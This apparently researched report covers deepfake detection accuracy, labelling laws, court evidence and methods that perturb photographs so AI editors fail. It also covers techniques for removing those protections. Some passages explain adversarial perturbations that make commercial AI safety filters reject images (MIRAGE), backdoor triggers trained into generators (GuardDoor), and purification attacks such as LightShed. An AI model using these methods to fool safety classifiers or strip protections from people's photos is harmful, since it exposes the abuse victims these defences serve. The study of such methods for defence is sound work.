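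Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio that people flagged as suspicious during 2024. They measured the detectors by AUC, the probability that a random fake gets a higher score than a random genuine item, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three open-source image detectors scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on their developers' test sets but between 0.52 and 0.56 on these images. The best commercial products judged 82 percent of images, 89 percent of audio and 78 percent of video correctly. When the best image product called something fake, it was nearly always right, but it missed 29 percent of the fakes. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the clips.

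Newer tests give similar results. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested commercial tools on political images and videos from social media in September 2025. The tools were 49 to 94 percent accurate on images and 45 to 77 percent accurate on video. Most of the material was fake, so calling everything fake would have been about 86 percent accurate on the images and 82 percent on the videos, better than any of the tools did on video.

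Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, tested 15 published detectors on pictures from 26 recent generators, and most did about as well as a coin toss. After the researchers trained detectors on a sample of the new pictures, the best reached 88.5 percent. The test pictures came from the same generators as the training sample, though, so this result may not hold for later generators.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) may be the most realistic test of detection. It uses 600 fabricated or edited images that had circulated online, many in support of false claims about events, and 638 genuine photographs. Ten specialised detectors scored 58 percent on average, where guessing would score 50. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, did best with 79 percent, catching 60 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagging fewer than 2 percent of the photographs. Some general-purpose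 models can also use facts about the world. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the burning Hollywood sign partly because the sign had survived the fire. Such facts help with famous places but not with a picture of a town councillor.

For a platform, false alarms matter as much as missed fakes. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) report on a detector that their own company sells. When set to wrongly flag 1 percent of genuine items, it caught 58 percent of the fake images and 24 percent of the fake videos in Chandra and colleagues' collection. If a platform ran it on 10,000 pictures, 100 of them fake, it would flag 58 fakes and 99 genuine pictures, so most of the pictures it flagged would be genuine.

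### What warnings do to viewers

Warnings change beliefs, though not completely. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed misleading AI-generated images to more than 7,500 Americans in two experiments published in 2025. Every label they tried made people less likely to believe the claim that came with the image. Labels that only said AI had made the image did little to change whether people would share or like the post. Clark and Lewandowsky similarly found that viewers warned about a fake confession still relied on it.

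When only some synthetic images are labelled, viewers may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues demonstrated this with written headlines in 2020. When some false headlines carried a warning, participants found the unmarked false headlines more believable than they would have with no warnings at all. Lin and colleagues raise the same worry about images. If the effect extends to pictures, Instagram's 15 labels may have made the other 90 images slightly more convincing.

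Pennycook's team also found that the effect disappeared when they marked some of the true headlines as verified, because readers no longer assumed that an unmarked headline had passed a check. This is probably the best experimental argument for verifying real pictures as well as labelling synthetic ones.

### Real footage dismissed as fake

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that fakes give dishonest people, who can dismiss genuine evidence as fabricated. A politician's supporters can also make this claim. In January 2021 some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that a video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake, although Trump had posted it.

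Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real scandal involving a politician or watched it on video, and some then read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. The denial won back some support among those who had read about the scandal, but it generally failed among those who had watched the video. The experiments date from 2020 to 2022, when convincing fake video was still rare, so video evidence may be easier to deny now.

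Fakes can also make people distrust genuine news. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick reported an experiment in which a deepfake of Barack Obama left British viewers uncertain more often than it deceived them, and the uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less. In *Deepfakes are here*, published by Good Authority, they warned that distrust could spread to all news on social media.

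Cameras that sign a picture at the moment of capture are meant to solve this problem. They would help a newspaper defend a genuine photograph of Ruiz taking an envelope of cash. But a camera pointed at a screen will put a valid signature on a photograph of a fake. Nikon suspended its signing service in 2025 after a user showed that one model's multiple-exposure mode could sign a picture the camera hadn't taken. Most genuine pictures still have no signature, and a witness who films the police may have good reasons not to attach a record of the device. If viewers came to expect a signature, the liar's dividend would grow, because genuine pictures without one would be easier to dismiss as fake.

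### The marking laws

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, and companies that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they did so. People acting privately are exempt from the disclosure duty, and artists and satirists have a lighter version of it. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to make their output detectable. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

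California's AI Transparency Act applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free public tool that checks whether a file came from their own generator. From January 2027, California will also require large platforms to show users the provenance data they find in a file, the step that was least reliable in the audits.

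Compliance has started slowly. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, a joint test with the human-rights group WITNESS, examined 13 companies in August. The testers could find no dedicated public detector from seven of them, and only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator. Neither law can do much about someone who runs a free model at home, and people planning to deceive have the strongest reason to use one.

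### Sexual forgeries and evidence in court

A label does almost nothing for the victim of a sexual forgery, because the harm doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. Labelling laws therefore cannot replace removal or rules that stop the image from being made.

A hidden mark may still help a victim find someone to sue. If the tools the Lancaster boys used had put a watermark or signed record in the pictures, and it had survived, the families could have asked the company concerned for its records instead of suing companies they cannot identify.

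A party that offers a picture in court must show that the picture is what the party claims. Under the federal rules, the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree, and testimony from someone who was there is usually sufficient. The federal judiciary's advisory committee has drafted a stricter rule for cases where the other side produces evidence of fabrication, but in 2025 it kept the draft in reserve.

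Courts have already dealt with both fabricated evidence and attempts to dismiss recordings as possible fakes. In 2025 a judge in Alameda County, California, threw out a housing case after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness. In 2023, in a suit over a fatal Autopilot crash, Tesla's lawyers declined to confirm recorded statements by Elon Musk, arguing that famous people are often the subject of deepfakes. The judge in that case called the argument deeply troubling and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath. Small edits may be harder to catch than either tactic. Yu and colleagues' collection includes a photograph submitted as proof that a fire hazard was gone, but someone had erased two parked vehicles from it.

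A detector's result is useful in court mainly when it is positive. If the other evidence leaves a judge thinking that a disputed video is as likely to be fake as genuine, then on Miyachi and Uys's figures for video, a positive result raises the probability that it is fake from 50 to 96 percent. A negative result lowers it only to about 43 percent, so it is poor proof that the video is real. These figures assume that the video resembles the ones in the test, and an opposing expert will point out that nobody knows the error rate for a generator released last month.

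Older kinds of proof are often stronger, such as an unedited original, the uploader's phone or a witness who can say where the person was that day. In Ruiz's case, the freelance photographer can bring the portrait to court. If the face, light and tilt of the head match those in the naked picture, the jury can see how somebody made it.

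## The case for immunizing photographs before they are misused

Watermarks and lawsuits help only after somebody has made a fake, and rules for toolmakers help only if toolmakers obey them. Supporters of immunization would rather protect the photograph itself. Suppose Jessica Guistolise had immunized her family photo before posting it on Facebook. The man who copied it would have copied the perturbation too, and if the method worked as intended, his software would have produced a blur or an image of a stranger. She would not have needed a court, the man's name or a foreign government's help. The protection would also have worked on his own computer, where no platform could see what he was doing.

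Hadi Salman, who led early work on this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said the aim was to "fortify" images before people upload them, according to VentureBeat's *MIT CSAIL unveils PhotoGuard, an AI defense against unauthorized image manipulation*. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) accept that nobody can rule out forgery altogether, because a skilled person can still use Photoshop. They want only to make AI editing harder and more expensive. If most abusers are like the Lancaster boys, even partial protection might prevent a lot of abuse.

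### Pushing a photograph towards a useless result

Researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny, calculated changes to a picture can make image-recognition software mistake one thing for another. Such changes are normally a way to attack software, but PhotoGuard, the MIT team's method, uses them against the image generator to protect the person in the photo.

Let x be the photograph, which a computer stores as three colour values per pixel, each between 0 and 255, and let δ be the perturbation. The generator's encoder, E, compresses a photograph into the latent. The cheaper version of PhotoGuard looks for the δ that makes

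‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖²

as small as possible without changing any colour value by more than a fixed limit. The double bars measure the distance between two lists of numbers, and z_target is the latent of something useless, such as a plain grey image. If the search succeeds, the photograph still looks normal to people, but its latent resembles that of a grey rectangle.

Salman and colleagues set the limit at 16 steps out of 255, about 6 percent of the range. The search uses the same kind of calculation that trains neural networks, but it changes the photograph and keeps the network fixed. For every colour value, the software works out whether a slight increase or decrease would bring the latent closer to the target. It moves each value two steps in that direction, pulls back any value more than 16 steps from the original, and repeats this 200 times. Each change is small, but a photograph has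 hundreds of thousands of colour values, and the changes all work together to move the latent closer to the target.

This version disrupts the photograph but not the text prompt. When the team took an immunized photo of two men watching tennis and asked for a wedding, the result had visible flaws but still showed two men in wedding suits. They therefore built a stronger version that targets the whole editing process. If f is the complete editor and x_target is a useless picture, this version minimises

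‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖²

under the same limit. The suits disappeared.

The full-diffusion version needs a lot of computation because the software has to trace the effect of every pixel back through each round of noise removal. That exhausted the memory of a 40-gigabyte graphics card, so the team traced only a few rounds. *Optimization-Free Image Immunization Against Diffusion-Based Editing* (2024) reports that PhotoGuard takes more than ten minutes and at least 15 gigabytes of memory per image. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), using a newer card and a smaller search in *SPIN*, measured 311 seconds for the full-diffusion version and 8.4 seconds for the encoder version.

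Salman and colleagues tested both the encoder and full-diffusion versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, comparing 60 edits of protected photographs with the same edits of the unprotected originals. One of their measures was SSIM, a visual similarity score on which identical pictures get 1. Random noise of the same strength gave 0.75, the encoder version 0.58 and the full-diffusion version 0.50. For each comparison, they first found a random seed (the number that fixes the generator's starting noise) that produced a realistic edit of the original, then reused it on the protected copy. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but an abuser could keep trying new seeds on the protected copy until one worked.

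SSIM also shows only that an edit came out differently, not that it failed. *Edit Away and My Face Will not Stay* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to put a hat on someone. The edit still added a hat to the protected photo, but a green one instead of one in another colour. This failed defence scored better on SSIM than one that had worked.

### When the abuser trains a model on several photographs

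PhotoGuard is designed for cases where the abuser feeds one photograph into an editor. He can instead train a model on several photographs of the same woman, as the makers of downloadable add-ons for particular people do. DreamBooth, a common technique, needs only a handful of pictures to retrain a general image generator until a rare made-up word, such as "sks", stands for the woman. The user can then ask for "a photo of sks person" in any scene, without editing any of her photographs.

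A defender cannot simply target the finished model, because the abuser has not trained it yet. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, therefore treat the problem as one optimisation inside another:

choose δ to maximise L(θ*, x), where θ* minimises T(θ, x + δ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. T is the abuser's training error on the protected photographs, and L is the resulting model's error on the genuine ones. The defender chooses the protected photographs so that L is large even when the abuser trains on them as well as he can.

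Nobody can calculate exactly which perturbations would most disrupt an abuser's model, so the study's best method trains a stand-in for that model. The software trains a copy of the stand-in on a few clean photographs and adjusts the perturbations to increase the copy's errors. It then trains the stand-in itself on the newly perturbed photographs and repeats the cycle. The process took about five minutes on a data-centre graphics card.

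The researchers tested the method on 50 people from a public collection of face photographs, using four protected pictures of each. When they trained models on unprotected photographs, a face detector found no face in 7 percent of the generated pictures, compared with 63 percent when the photographs were protected. Where the detector found a face, protection reduced its similarity to the real person from 0.63 to 0.33, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The effect was smaller on a set of celebrity portraits, where similarity fell from 0.68 to 0.50. In a survey, 40 people looked at six generated pictures per model and on average recognised the right person in 3.7 of them without protection and 1.2 with it.

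The perturbations also worked when the abuser trained with LoRA, a technique that needs less computing power and that many add-ons use, or started from a different version of Stable Diffusion than the defender had expected. But the method depends on the abuser having few clean pictures. When two of the four training photographs were unprotected, similarity recovered to 0.53, and with three it reached 0.61, almost the same as with no protection. Most people already have unprotected photographs online. Le and colleagues suggest that social networks could solve this by protecting every photograph, with lawmakers' support, but that would not change the pictures people have already copied.

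### Keeping the face and replacing the rest

To regenerate only the clothing, the user or the software draws a mask around the face, and the editor discards everything outside it, including any perturbation there. *DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) therefore perturbs only the part an abuser would want to keep.

DiffusionGuard exploits the unusual order in which editors built for masked pictures work. An ordinary generator starts with rough outlines and adds detail later, but a masked editor reproduces the face in the first round of noise removal. DiffusionGuard therefore targets only that round, making the network's first noise estimate as large as possible. Each step of its search for a protective alteration needs only one pass through the network, and it achieved in 11 seconds what took PhotoGuard 90. Because the defender cannot know exactly where the abuser will draw the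 mask, the software varies the mask's outline at random during the search.

Choi and colleagues tested DiffusionGuard on Stable Diffusion's masked editor with 42 pictures, mostly celebrity portraits, in 2,100 combinations of picture, mask and prompt. They mainly measured how closely the change in the picture matched the change the prompt asked for. When the abuser used the mask the defender had planned for, the score fell from 24.4 without protection to 21.2 with PhotoGuard and 19.0 with DiffusionGuard. With unfamiliar masks, it fell from 24.3 to 23.3 and 21.8. PhotoGuard lost most of its effect, and although DiffusionGuard did better, a drop of about a tenth doesn't show that the edits were unusable. Human raters also judged DiffusionGuard the better protection, but they only compared the two methods' results with each other, so their ratings don't show that the edits were unusable either.

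The prompts put people in places such as a hospital or a gym, so these results are weak evidence about nudes. According to *BODYBENCH* (2026), a set of test pictures for nudification, defences designed for face swaps do not transfer to nudification. It uses computer-generated people because undressing real people for research would itself be abuse, which makes the usual test pictures unsuitable. One earlier method, *TarPro* (Shen, Quan and colleagues, 2025), specifically targets sexual edits. It trains a small network to produce perturbations that block those edits while still allowing others, such as brightening the picture or changing the background.

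Wang and colleagues' method, FaceLock, lets the edit succeed but changes the face. It perturbs the photograph to maximise the difference, as measured by a face-recognition network, between the original face and the face that comes out of the encoder and decoder. A second term increases the difference in more general visual features, because the team found that people could still recognise the face when the perturbation fooled only the face-recognition network.

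Wang and colleagues tested FaceLock on portraits with InstructPix2Pix, a 2023 editor that follows written instructions, using 25 requests. The similarity between the edited and original faces was 0.83 without protection, 0.59 with PhotoGuard's encoder version and 0.32 with FaceLock. In one example, a request to add sunglasses to an elderly man produced a young woman in sunglasses. The perturbation became visible at two and a half times the chosen limit.

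This goal suits sexual forgeries well. A nude picture that nobody recognises as Guistolise harms her much less than one with her face, and it would not count as a picture of an identifiable person under the Take It Down Act. But some tools paste the original face back onto the finished picture, which FaceLock could not prevent.

### Interfering with the link between words and picture

Another group of methods targets cross-attention, the part of the generator that connects the prompt to places in the picture. The network represents each patch of the picture and each word of the prompt as a list of numbers. It multiplies these lists to get a score for every pair of patch and word, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 for each patch. For the prompt "a beach at sunset", the word "sunset" gets a large share in patches of sky, so the editor changes the sky and not the sand.

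Lo, Yeo and colleagues (2024), in *Distraction is All You Need*, choose a perturbation that reduces these shares in the region the prompt refers to, so the editor fails to locate where to make the change. Their method needs less memory than PhotoGuard's full-diffusion version. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits*, also raise the shares everywhere else, which misdirects the edit, and increase the network's errors in estimating noise. They report better protection than earlier methods.

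Some newer editors keep the photograph as a reference throughout the edit. In *DeContext as Defense*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2025) found that information from the photograph reaches the finished picture in these editors mainly through attention layers that handle words and image together. Their method weakens those connections, and they report that it consistently blocked unwanted edits by FLUX Kontext and Step1X-Edit, two freely available editors. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) also lists methods against face swaps and against models that turn a photograph into a video.

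### The strongest methods of 2026

SPIN, the method that Gu and colleagues published in October, aims at the final edited picture, as PhotoGuard's full-diffusion version does, but avoids most of the cost. The generator's formula for mixing a latent with noise, rearranged, gives a quick guess at the finished latent from any point in the process:

ẑ₀ = (z − √(1 − a) · ε̂) / √a

where z is the noisy latent, a sets how much of the photograph survives in it, and ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise. SPIN makes this guess early on, for four slightly different random continuations of the edit. It then looks for the perturbation that moves the four guesses, on average, as far as possible from the latent of the unprotected edit. Using several continuations makes it less likely that the perturbation works only for one prompt. It takes about 16 seconds per picture on a high-end consumer graphics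 card.

Gu and colleagues halved the usual limit on pixel changes to 8 steps out of 255 and tested 500 pictures on Stable Diffusion 3 and InstructPix2Pix. They designed each perturbation to block one editing instruction, then tested it against that instruction and five others. An edit counted as blocked if two AI models both classified it as ignoring the instruction or badly damaging the picture. The measure is from *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (2025), which criticises scores that only measure how far two pictures differ. The table shows the percentage of edits blocked.

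| Method | Stable Diffusion 3, same instruction | Stable Diffusion 3, new instructions | InstructPix2Pix, same instruction | InstructPix2Pix, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 58 | 67 | 83 | 82 |
| PhotoGuard, full diffusion | 66 | 64 | 83 | 81 |
| Lo and colleagues' attention method | 68 | 58 | 86 | 82 |
| SPIN | 90 | 85 | 94 | 91 |

Every method scores above 80 percent on InstructPix2Pix, so Stable Diffusion 3 is the harder test, and SPIN is well ahead on it. But SPIN blocked 85 percent of new instructions, and an abuser can try more than once. If attempts were independent, ten tries would give about an 80 percent chance of at least one usable picture. Attempts on the same photograph probably aren't independent, so the real figure is likely lower, but a success rate per edit still makes the protection look stronger than it is. The defenders also had access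 to the editing models they were protecting against.

Protection that requires access to an editor's underlying model is not possible with the commercial editors most people use, because companies such as OpenAI and Google keep their models private. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested PhotoGuard and several later methods on GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Grok Imagine, and found that none of them gave much protection. Its own method makes an ordinary photograph resemble forbidden material closely enough that the safety filter, which checks each uploaded picture before editing starts, rejects it.

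Nasery and colleagues cannot see inside those filters either, so they use a group of public image-recognition and moderation models as substitutes. Let F₁ to Fₙ be these models, each of which turns a picture into a list of numbers. The method maximises

Σᵢ sim(Fᵢ(x + δ), Fᵢ(forbidden material))

where sim is a measure of how closely two lists point in the same direction. The forbidden material consists of five sexually explicit pictures and three written descriptions. A perturbation that fools many different models at once has a good chance of fooling one that the team has never seen.

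With the limit at 16 steps, the three editors refused more than 88 percent of requests involving 148 protected pictures. Because the filter rejects the picture itself, the wording of the request makes no difference. Nasery and colleagues argue that incentives help too, since companies would rather refuse some harmless requests than produce something illegal. But providers change their filters without notice, and the success rate on Grok varied noticeably during June 2026. Stronger perturbations also leave visible marks.

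MIRAGE is probably more useful against political and commercial fakes than against nudes. In the Reuters test, ChatGPT and Gemini already refused nearly all requests for sexualised pictures, but they might well produce a picture of Dana Ruiz on a yacht. The perturbation would have no effect on a nudification site that runs a free model with no safety filter. Nasery and colleagues suggest combining their method with PhotoGuard's and call their first results promising.

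Social networks use similar filters, so Instagram's software might also flag a portrait that Google's software classifies as explicit. Ruiz's protected photograph could disappear from her own campaign page. A 14-year-old could face much worse trouble if software mistook a school portrait for sexual material. Nobody should offer this protection to children before testing it on the networks where they post.

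### Who should supply the protection

Salman and colleagues do not think individuals can protect themselves for long. Someone could remove the perturbation by cropping or filtering the photograph. Salman and colleagues also worry that a perturbation designed for today's generators may not affect later ones, which matters because a photograph that Ruiz posts today may stay online for 20 years.

*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* proposes that the companies that develop image generators should provide and maintain the protection. Each company would run a service through which people and platforms could immunize photographs against its models. It would also train each new model to fail on photographs carrying the old perturbations, which would act as a hidden trigger, or backdoor. This would avoid the usual contest between the people who build perturbations and the people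 who build models, which the model builders eventually win. The paper's lead author, Hadi Salman, has also called for rules requiring companies to protect users' pictures, according to MIT EECS's *Using AI to protect against AI image manipulation*.

*GuardDoor* (2025) describes a working version of part of this idea. Its developers retrain a generator's encoder to recognise a faint trigger in protected photographs, and they report that this protection is harder to remove than PhotoGuard's.

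A company willing to do all this could simply refuse to undress people, which would protect everyone from fabricated nudity without any effort on their part. But a trigger in Ruiz's photograph could also signal that she objects to appearing on a yacht, which a filter could not detect. The more serious problem is that the proposal depends on a company's cooperation, which removes much of immunization's appeal. The operators of nudification sites have no reason to cooperate, and people who run older models at home would be unaffected.

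### What people can use today

As of early December 2026, no phone maker, camera maker or large social network appears to offer immunization against AI editing. Several research teams, including those behind PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard and FaceLock, have published their code. To use it, Ruiz would need a powerful graphics card and some programming skill, and would have to guess which editor an abuser might use. The closest thing to a consumer product is Glaze, free software from the University of Chicago that artists use to stop generators from imitating their style, but it isn't designed to protect a person's photograph from editing.

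Computing time is becoming less of a reason not to immunize photographs. *DiffVax* describes a network that, once trained, immunizes a picture in milliseconds, which its developers say is 250,000 times faster than running a new search for each picture. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) describes a single perturbation, computed in advance, that software can add to any photograph. A social network could run either method on every upload.

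Protecting every photo of a person would be harder. According to *BlurGuard* (2025), which describes another protection method, the perturbation is useless once an unprotected copy is public, because the abuser can edit that copy instead. A phone could immunize a selfie as its owner took it, but not the yearbook pictures the Lancaster boys used. Protecting the faces they took from FaceTime chats would have required perturbing live video.

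## Whether immunization survives attempts to undo it

If Instagram had immunized every photograph that the Lancaster boys copied from it, whether that stopped them would have depended on what they did next. The designers of immunization methods usually test a simple case, in which somebody puts the protected photo straight into an editor, often the one they designed the perturbation for. The best methods do well on that test, and SPIN blocked 85 to 94 percent of edits. Critics answer that nobody can change the perturbation once the photograph is online, while an abuser can process the photo before editing it, switch to another editor or wait a year for a better one.

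### The same dispute over face recognition

Researchers had this argument a few years earlier about companies that scrape named photos from the web to train face-recognition software. Fawkes, a free tool from 2020, makes small changes to a person's photos so that software trained on them learns misleading features and fails to recognise her in an ordinary picture, such as one taken by a stalker.

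In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photos of celebrities. In each of 20 runs, they chose a different celebrity and perturbed every picture the facial recognition software would use to learn that person's face. A standard model then misidentified the protected people 55 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for unprotected people.

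The team then tested how the company could respond. Because anyone could run the tools, the team perturbed photos of other people and trained a model to treat the clean and perturbed versions of a face alike. The retrained model recognised protected people as well as it recognised everyone else. The team also trained a detector that caught 99.8 percent of perturbed pictures and was almost never wrong when it flagged one. A company could use it to discard the protected pictures and keep any clean ones it had found.

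A company could also wait for a better facial recognition model. An update to Fawkes in April 2021 always fooled the model it targeted, but it failed against MagFace, which other researchers had published a month earlier. Switching to the update also did little to protect people who had used the older version. When half of a person's pictures carried the old perturbation and half the new one, even the targeted model misidentified her only 6 percent of the time.

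Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people who perturb their photos are not in an arms race with the companies that scrape them, because better protection cannot be added to photos that have already been copied. A perturbed photo has to defeat every later model, including models trained to resist it, while the company needs to succeed only once. An immunized portrait of Dana Ruiz has the same weakness, because her face will be much the same in ten years. The comparison is weaker on resources, since a scraping company employs engineers and most people who make sexual forgeries do not.

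### Why a perturbation can fail on an unfamiliar model

A rough calculation explains both why tiny changes work and why they may stop working when the abuser uses a different editor. Take one of the numbers in an editor's latent, and let gᵢ be the amount by which it moves when colour value i in the photograph rises by one step. If the perturbation changes that colour value by δᵢ, the number moves in total by about

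Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The defender has the editor's encoder, so she knows gᵢ, the editor's sensitivity to each colour value. She gives each change δᵢ the same sign as gᵢ, which makes every term in Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ positive. If another editor's sensitivities, hᵢ, are unrelated to the first's, about half the terms in Σᵢ hᵢδᵢ are negative and the sum mostly cancels out. With N colour values of similar sensitivity, the push on the first editor grows in proportion to N, and the push on the other only in proportion to √N. A photo of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, so the perturbation would push the first editor almost 900 times as hard as the other.

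The real gap between models is much smaller, because developers train them on similar pictures and often reuse parts of older models. That is probably why Anti-DreamBooth still worked when the abuser used a different version of Stable Diffusion. But Nasery and colleagues, who designed MIRAGE, found that PhotoGuard and several later methods gave little protection against three commercial editors. The age of the model also matters. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues perturbed ordinary pictures to fool four image-recognition networks that were among the best in 2015. The pictures also fooled other networks of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

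Designers have tried to build perturbations that carry over. Some recent open editors use a vision-language model, which reads the photograph and the written request together, to tell the generator what to change. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiE-VL*, perturb the photograph so that this model misreads both. Their software varies the conditions during its search and looks for the δ that minimises the average of

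sim(h(T(x + δ)), h(x))

where h is the model's internal representation, sim measures how alike two representations are, and T is compression, resizing or no change at all. The search also varies the request and the developer's standing instructions to the model.

Zhao and colleagues protected 100 pictures with DiE-VL and tried 200 editing tasks with requests that the search had not used. Compared with the best rival protection, DiE-VL reduced how well the results followed the request by 81 percent on Step1X-Edit and by 72 percent on Qwen-Image-Edit. It also beat its rivals after compression and resizing. However, the method assumes that every editor uses the vision-language model on which the defenders ran their search. The test did not cover editors built on a different model or deliberate attempts to clean the picture.

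### Purification by accident and on purpose

The first challenge to PhotoGuard came within months and required no special software. Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein (2023) found in *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* that Stable Diffusion could again edit protected pictures convincingly once they were saved as compressed JPEG files. Blurring, rotating and flipping the pictures did not have this effect. The paper showed example pictures but gave no success rates. People routinely compress pictures for ordinary reasons, so a perturbation might disappear before any abuser saw the photograph.

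Later work is more encouraging. In *PREEMPT*, Tang and Bharati (2026) compressed, blurred, cropped and brightened pictures that carried PhotoGuard or one of three other protections. Recognition software rated the pictures about as far from the originals as it had before the processing, which suggests the perturbation was still present but doesn't prove it would still spoil an edit. They also ran chains of four steps that mixed such processing with AI edits, and the protected pictures still drifted further from the originals than unprotected ones did. Since Sandoval-Segura and colleagues offered only examples, the more encouraging conclusion is probably the safer one for ordinary compression.

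Deliberate removal is a harder test, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues give a reason to think no perturbation can pass it indefinitely. People can still recognize the person in a protected photograph, so the information the perturbation is meant to hide from software is still there, and some procedure for recovering it must exist. Their argument doesn't establish how hard that procedure is to find, but in 2023 finding it still seemed to need specialists.

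Most purification methods now use image generators, which learn to remove noise by training on a vast number of ordinary pictures. A program adds random noise to a protected photo and has a generator rebuild it. The generator restores the face but not the perturbation, because ordinary pictures don't contain perturbations. Too much noise loses the face as well, so purification works if some level of noise destroys the perturbation but keeps the person recognizable. Such a level is more likely to exist because a perturbation has to be too faint for people to notice.

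IMPRESS, an early purification method, targeted Glaze, a tool artists use to protect their style from imitation. Glaze's developers tested IMPRESS and reported several limitations in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). One was that IMPRESS had little effect for artists who were not already famous enough to feature in the generator's training pictures. If that held generally, purification would also have little effect on protected photos of private people, who rarely feature in training pictures either.

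### Tests with human judges and newer models

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the most careful test of the artists' tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, which covered Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and Mist, another tool against style imitation. For each of ten artists, five historical and five living, they trained Stable Diffusion on 18 protected pictures, after applying one of four purification methods or none. They then trained it on unprotected pictures by the same artist and asked five people to compare each pair of results. People would prefer the imitation from protected art half the time if purification undid the protection completely, and almost never if the protection held.

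The best purification method combined existing software and needed no knowledge of how the protections worked. Against each of the three tools, its median score across the artists was above 40 percent. It did as well for living artists with little presence in the training data (43.5 percent) as for historical ones (42.2 percent), which weakens the defence that Shan and colleagues had offered. An imitator who tried all four methods and kept the best result did better still.

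Glaze also did worse than its developers reported, even when nobody tried to remove it. The original evaluation implied a score of at most 10 percent on this scale, and VentureBeat reported that Glaze prevented imitation more than 92 percent of the time under typical conditions. Hönig and colleagues got 30 percent with a standard training program, and traced the gap to small differences between that program and the one Glaze's developers used. Artists cannot choose an imitator's settings, so protection that depends on those settings is fragile.

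The people who compared the pictures were online workers, not artists, and a forgery of a particular woman has to be more exact than an imitation of a painter's style. The test is therefore better evidence about paintings than about faces, even though Le and colleagues designed Anti-DreamBooth to protect people.

In *LightShed* (2025), Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues took advantage of protection tools being public, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had done with Fawkes. They ran the tools on their own pictures and trained a network on the results to reconstruct the perturbation in a new picture. The software then subtracts the reconstruction. LightShed detected 99.98 percent of pictures protected with NightShade, a tool that corrupts models trained on an artist's work, and flagged no clean ones. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*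 (2025), this kind of removal works because perturbations are more regular than the pictures that carry them.

An abuser can use a publicly available protection tool to make examples for training a model that removes the protection. The Glaze Project keeps its code closed to make such attacks harder, but Foerster and colleagues needed only the tool's output to build their attack, LightShed. According to the project page, they share LightShed's code only on request and for research.

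*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary image models, which anyone can download or use online, could remove six kinds of protection from pictures, including watermarks, without special training. The most relevant was UnGANable, which protects faces from editing by GANs, an older type of image generator. The researchers used only faces that UnGANable had protected successfully, meaning that the edited versions no longer matched the right person. After the best open model cleaned the pictures, 78 percent of the edited versions matched the right person again. Simple smoothing alone brought the figure to 63 percent, so UnGANable was weak to begin with.

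They also tested Mist, on paintings by Van Gogh. When they trained Stable Diffusion on protected paintings, software that sorts pictures by artist listed Van Gogh among its top three guesses for 1 percent of the results. When they cleaned the paintings before training, the figure was 75 percent, compared with 48 percent for a method other researchers had built to defeat such protections. Newer and larger models generally removed more of the protection. If that pattern continues, improvements in image generators will also make protected photographs easier to clean.

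Pleimling and colleagues found, contrary to Foerster and colleagues, that LightShed failed to remove Mist properly. People in their small rating study clearly preferred pictures made from unprotected originals. A tool trained on known perturbations may therefore struggle with some of them, but this helps defenders little because the general-purpose models handled Mist better.

### Edits that succeed without any removal

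An abuser may not always need to remove the protection. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) edited photographs from a collection of about 8,000, with and without PhotoGuard, and used software to score how well each result matched the written request. In 54 to 68 percent of cases, depending on the request and the scoring method, the edit of the protected photo matched the request at least as well as the edit of the original.

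If PhotoGuard had no effect on this score, the figure would be about 50 percent, so the perturbation seems to have helped the editor slightly. Tang and colleagues suggest that the editor treats the perturbation as extra noise and replaces the noisy areas with new content, which gives the request more influence over the result.

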